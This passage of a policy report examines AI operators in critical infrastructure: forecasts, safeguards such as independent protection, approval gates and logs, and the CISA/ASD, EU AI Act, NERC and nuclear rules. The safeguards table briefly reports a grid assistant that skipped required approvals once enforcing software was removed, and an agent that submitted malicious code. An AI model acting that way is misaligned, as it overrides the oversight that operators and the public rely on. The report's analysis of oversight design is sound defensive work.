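The missing definition makes an enormous difference. Suppose the G20 countries together have one nationwide infrastructure failure a year, and misconfigured AI causes one in 20 of them. Over the 2.9 years from the announcement to the end of 2028, the chance of at least one failure caused by AI is

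1 − *e*^(−0.05 × 2.9) ≈ 13%

If the failure of one regional power company or waterworks also counts, there might be 50 failures a year. If AI causes the same share of them, the chance that the forecast comes true is above 99.9%. These rates are invented, but they show that the forecast could be unlikely or almost certain depending on which failures Gartner meant to count.

In Gartner's example, a predictive model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off whole regions. The example assumes that AI balances power grids in real time, but the uses that American and European utilities have disclosed are mostly forecasting, inspection and advice.

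The general idea is more plausible than the example. Gartner analyst Wam Voster expects the next great failure to come from something like a faulty update or "a misplaced decimal", and ordinary systems already fail in this way. Skinner reports that the US aviation regulator halted flights nationwide for hours in November 2026, and that officials blamed problems during an upgrade of old equipment, not AI. To confirm Gartner's forecast, investigators would have to show that an AI system was at fault rather than the conventional software around it. Many utilities may not keep the records needed to tell.

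## Safeguards, official guidance and law

Owners can put several barriers between an AI operator and serious harm. Engineers already use most of them with conventional automation, so much of the evidence for them comes from systems without AI.

| Safeguard | Routes to harm it mainly addresses | Example of it working |
|---|---|---|
| Protection the AI cannot alter | Mistakes, deception, misalignment | Automatic load shedding helped most of New England keep its power in 2003 |
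| Hard limits on commands | Mistakes, deception, misalignment | The Greek grid assistant skipped every required approval once researchers removed the software that enforced it |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | All four, including harmful orders from those in charge | A software maintainer refused an agent's malicious code in July 2026 |
| Separated networks | Attacks by outsiders | Access controls kept the Monterrey intruder out of the industrial network |
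| Complete logs | All four, but mostly after the event | Relay records helped investigators reconstruct the 2003 blackout |
| Varied suppliers and models | Mistakes and deception that would affect every copy of one model | In a replay of recorded attacks, pairs of models rarely failed together |
| Rehearsed manual fallback | Mistakes, misalignment, attacks | Crews restored power in Ukraine in 2015 and water in Braham in 2026 |

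### Protection the AI cannot alter

A protection system can stop a dangerous command whatever its cause, but only if the AI can't change the system's settings or switch it off. One way to arrange this is to surround AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that contain no AI. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC that covers this approach.

Suppose an AI operator sends one dangerous command a year, and the protection fails to stop one such command in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, harm occurs about once in 1,000 years. But suppose 5% of the dangerous commands have a cause that also disables the protection, such as a false reading from a sensor that both systems use. The yearly rate of harm is then

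0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or about once in 20 years. Better relays would barely change this figure, because nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Separate sensors would help much more.

Independent protection has drawbacks too. It sometimes disconnects healthy equipment, as relays did in 2003, widening the cascade. Engineers also have to update its settings as the grid changes. Updating them remotely is faster than visiting each substation, but an intruder might find the same route.

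### Limits and approvals

Hard limits are rules in ordinary software that the AI can't override. Google's cooling system and the plant at Yokkaichi both use them. On a grid, the right limit is hard to choose. A rule that an AI may disconnect at most 50 megawatts of customer demand would limit the damage from most mistakes. But in Ohio in 2003, operators needed to disconnect 1,500 megawatts to save the grid, and this rule would have stopped an AI from doing so. Limits also don't help when an AI fails to act.

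An owner can instead require a person's approval above the limit. This works only if approval requests are rare enough for people to take them seriously. Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful, and the approver blocks 80% of harmful commands but also wrongly blocks 2% of good ones. For every 1,000 commands, the approver blocks an average of 0.8 harmful ones and about 20 good ones. Only about one blocked command in 26 is harmful, so the approver may learn to stop blocking them.

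If approval covers only the 50 highest-impact commands, and the harmful command is among them, the approver stops about one harmless command, and nearly half of the objections are correct. But nobody sees a harmful command that the software has classed as minor.

### Networks and logs

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to send data out of the OT network to the AI rather than give the AI lasting access to that network. This protects against an intruder who takes over the AI, but if data can only travel outwards, the AI can only give advice, not issue commands. Supervised autonomy therefore needs either a path back into OT or an AI that runs inside it. An AI inside OT still needs updates from its supplier, and some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection.

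Staff can also bypass the separation. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for tools that employees use without approval, such as a public chatbot they ask for help with a fault. The owner's limits and logs do not cover that chatbot, but staff may still apply its advice at the plant.

Logs mostly help after something has gone wrong, and LLM agents make them harder to use. In their May 2026 guidance on AI agents, ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies warn that agents produce very large, repetitive logs.

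An agent that reads 100,000 tokens for each of 300 decisions a day processes 30 million tokens, or roughly 22 million words. Logging all that text is cheap, but a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,500 hours to read one day's log. Another program therefore has to do most of the reading, and it may miss problems.

### Different models and manual fallback

Using different models reduces the risk that one flaw affects every system at once. It may take some effort to find out whether two products really are different, because an AI system's supply chain includes data, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels, according to Thapa and colleagues. Two assistants with different brand names could run on the same model in the same data centre. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to ask suppliers for a list of components and where they host their models.

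Using different models also requires more testing, because a utility would need a long error-free record for each one. A small waterworks could hardly afford this, so it may have to rely on simpler backups.

Manual fallback is the most general safeguard because staff can use it without knowing why the AI failed. To maintain staff's manual skills, the agencies suggest training them to check the AI's output against other sources, including separate sensors and their own senses.

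Practice takes a moderate amount of staff time. If 20 operators each spend ten days a year running a simulator without AI, the total is 200 working days, or about one full-time job. The greater weakness is that restoring power by hand can take hours, while a cascading failure takes minutes.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA and ASD's ACSC published their principles for AI in OT with seven partner agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary. It has four principles, which ask owners to:

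- understand the risks of AI and train staff in them
- consider whether AI suits the task better than an established technology
- set up governance and test the AI thoroughly, first on equipment separate from the live plant
- build in human oversight and a safe way for the AI to fail.

The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology (OT). For other kinds of AI, they advise owners only to "limit" active control without a human in the loop. Their worked example is a cautious one, in which an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and the risk they name is replacing equipment too early.

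They also want owners to sign contracts that require suppliers to explain which AI features a product contains, report signs that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator turn those features off. This could help a small utility that can't inspect a model itself, if suppliers accept such terms from small customers.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

The second document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, deals mainly with LLM agents. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. It covers agents in IT environments and refers readers to the earlier principles for OT, but it is also intended for infrastructure owners.

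| Topic | AI in OT, December 2025 | AI agents, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | No safety decisions by language models | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only |
| Human control | Little active control without a human in the loop | Human approval before high-impact actions; designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need it |
| Access | Data goes out of OT, with no lasting access inwards | Minimum permissions, and temporary credentials for high-impact actions |
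| Records | Logs of inputs and outputs, with a separate identity for the AI | Logs of all agent activity, which agents can't edit |
| When the AI fails or is unsure | Return to conventional automation or manual control | Stop and refer the matter to a person |

Amazon's AI tools reportedly shared their users' permissions, so the company's coding incident would have been easier to analyse if the AI had had a separate identity.

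The May guidance advises using LLM agents only for low-risk tasks. Read literally, this rules them out of a grid control room, because switching high-voltage lines is not low-risk. But the agencies also explain how to approve an agent's high-stakes actions, with agreement from several agents and then from a person. They may expect some owners to use agents for riskier tasks than they advise. Requiring several agents to agree may add little protection, because similar checks in NRT-Bench helped one model and had no measurable effect on another.

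The advice that an AI agent should stop when unsure suits office work better than grid operation. Customer records stay as they were if the agent stops while updating them, but a grid with an overloaded line keeps getting worse while the agent waits. For operational technology (OT), returning control to conventional automation is therefore a better default than stopping.

Neither document includes measurements of how well its safeguards work. The May guidance acknowledges that gaps in current tests can make it almost impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. It recommends expanding an agent's autonomy in stages and assuming that the agent may behave unexpectedly. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate, the parent body of ASD's ACSC, cited an incident involving an AI agent as an example of the unintended behaviour that the guidance describes. ASD (2026) again advised having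 a person review and approve what agents do.

Both documents are addressed to owners, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to misuse an obedient AI.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The rules for high-risk systems like these were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

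As of December 2026, the high-risk duties therefore do not yet apply to infrastructure. When they do, suppliers will have to document their systems, show that the systems meet the requirements, monitor them in use and report serious incidents. The Act does not ban full autonomy. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, it requires a design that lets competent people oversee the system and, where relevant, includes built-in constraints that the system can't override.

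Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A utility could therefore avoid these duties for years by installing an AI operator early. Regulators will have to decide whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, a utility could run a very different AI under the old exemption.

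Under the amended law, a system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only to improve performance or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI that switched lines to save money could therefore still be high-risk.

In May 2026, before this amendment, the European Commission published draft guidelines with examples. The table lists some of the examples from the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page.

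| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability, load distribution or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning a control room of a likely outage |
| Water | Measuring pressure in the supply; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |
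| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights | Analysing traffic without changing the signals |

None of the electricity examples is an AI that opens breakers. The traffic-light example suggests that such an AI would be high-risk, because it too changes a physical system directly.

The boundary for decision support is much less clear. The draft treats anomaly detection as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it only gives a human operator something to check. In a control room, the same program could fit both descriptions. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances. It accepts that an error in the system could affect grid stability, but reasons that the link between the system and the harm is not direct.

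The draft also limits the high-risk category to owners that a government has designated as critical entities under a separate EU directive, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. A waterworks without that status could run the same AI without the high-risk duties, even though small waterworks often have the weakest security.

The guidelines are not law, but Secure Privacy expects regulators to start from them. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

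### North American grid standards

Companies that run the North American grid must follow NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) cybersecurity standards. Tom Alrich explains in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that these contain no rules for or against AI because NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI became important. But one standard, CIP-004, requires background checks and training before people get electronic access to the systems that run the grid, and an AI agent can't meet those conditions.

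Alrich writes that several well-known people in grid security were discussing how to change the CIP standards to allow AI, and he strongly opposes treating agents like vetted staff. He argues that the grid needs complete certainty, and that nobody can fully audit a large language model or be sure of having fixed a fault in it. That standard is too strict, because human operators make switching errors too. His point about repairs is stronger, because a utility that retrains an operator or corrects a line of ordinary code knows fairly well what has changed, while a correction to a language model may leave the same fault in a slightly different form.

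According to Alrich, the CIP standards don't cover AI that only advises people, because they apply to systems that can affect the grid within 15 minutes. But an operator in an emergency might follow bad advice within one minute. The exemption therefore depends on the operator checking the advice.

Regulators have started to apply existing rules to AI tools. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* lists AI tools' access under CIP-004 as one of the lessons from the 2026 audits by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves NERC's standards. Another standard, CIP-010, requires utilities to keep a record of approved software and control changes to it. According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a supplier's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without changing anything in that record. The utility might then keep relying on test results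 that no longer apply.

NERC's newest AI-related standards concern the electricity that AI uses. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC sent federal regulators a proposal on large computing centres in November. The proposal would cover sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. These rules treat an AI data centre as a large electricity customer, and would apply equally to a site that mined cryptocurrency.

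### Nuclear regulators

Nuclear rules leave less room for an AI operator. At existing American power reactors, only licensed operators may manipulate the controls, and licences go to people who have passed an examination. Conventional automatic systems already regulate and shut down reactors, but replacing the operators with AI would require a rule change or an exemption.

In its 2023 AI strategy, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission described four levels of AI use, from giving people insights to making decisions without them, and expected to apply more scrutiny at the higher levels. In a joint 2024 paper, the American, British and Canadian regulators linked the necessary precautions to the AI's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. They advised developers to start from existing nuclear standards, because standards for nuclear AI would take a long time to write. Both documents describe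 the regulators' approach and do not create a separate licence for AI.

### The dispute over human approval

The main argument for keeping people in the loop is that AI handles unfamiliar situations poorly. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that people remain responsible for safety whatever tools they use. They also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before operators know about it.

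The opposing argument is that people are becoming too slow for grids with less spinning mass and for attackers who use AI. Thapa and colleagues note that infrastructure security has long been based on the assumption that decisions are made at a human pace. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a constant stream of alerts and suggestions from AI can overload operators and delay their responses, so adding an AI adviser could slow down a human-run control room.

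A simple comparison shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *q* be the share of the AI's commands that are harmful, *c* the share of those that an approver stops, and *d* the share of good commands that come too late because of the wait. If a harmful command and a late one do equal damage, approval helps when

*q* × *c* > (1 − *q*) × *d*

If 1% of commands are harmful and the approver stops half of them, approval is worthwhile only when it makes fewer than about one good command in 200 come too late. Planned switching easily meets this condition because maintenance can usually wait. In a voltage rise as fast as Spain's in 2025, most commands that had to wait for approval would come too late.

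An emergency may also make the AI less reliable. If 20% of its commands were harmful, requiring approval would still be worthwhile even if up to one in eight good commands came too late. The value of approval in an emergency therefore depends on whether the AI's errors or the delays increase more. Supporters of autonomy tend to assume that the AI stays reliable, while supporters of approval tend to assume that the operator has time to think. No published study has measured both errors and delays on a grid.

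Protection systems already act without human approval, but their record does not show that a far more complex language model should be allowed to do the same. ERCOT stresses that real-time operations need quick decisions, yet it proposes using AI to support those decisions. Texas RE (2026), which oversees grid reliability in Texas, likewise described AI in March as something that "supports human decisions".

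Automated attacks are a better reason to give defensive AI more autonomy. If an intruder can cross from the office network to OT in 20 minutes and the security team takes 30 minutes to approve a response, the approval comes too late. Even so, ASD (2026) advised in July that organisations using AI agents for cyber defence should begin with lower-risk tasks and keep human approval for high-impact actions. Some defensive actions are easy to reverse. Disconnecting the office network from OT usually leaves the plant running, but disconnecting the control room from its substations would leave operators unable to see the grid.

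People can also give their approval in advance. Automatic load shedding already works this way. An owner could authorise an AI to connect reactors when the voltage passes a set level, or to isolate the office network during an attack, and require approval for everything else. This removes the delay without letting the AI choose its own powers, but it works only for emergencies that someone has foreseen.
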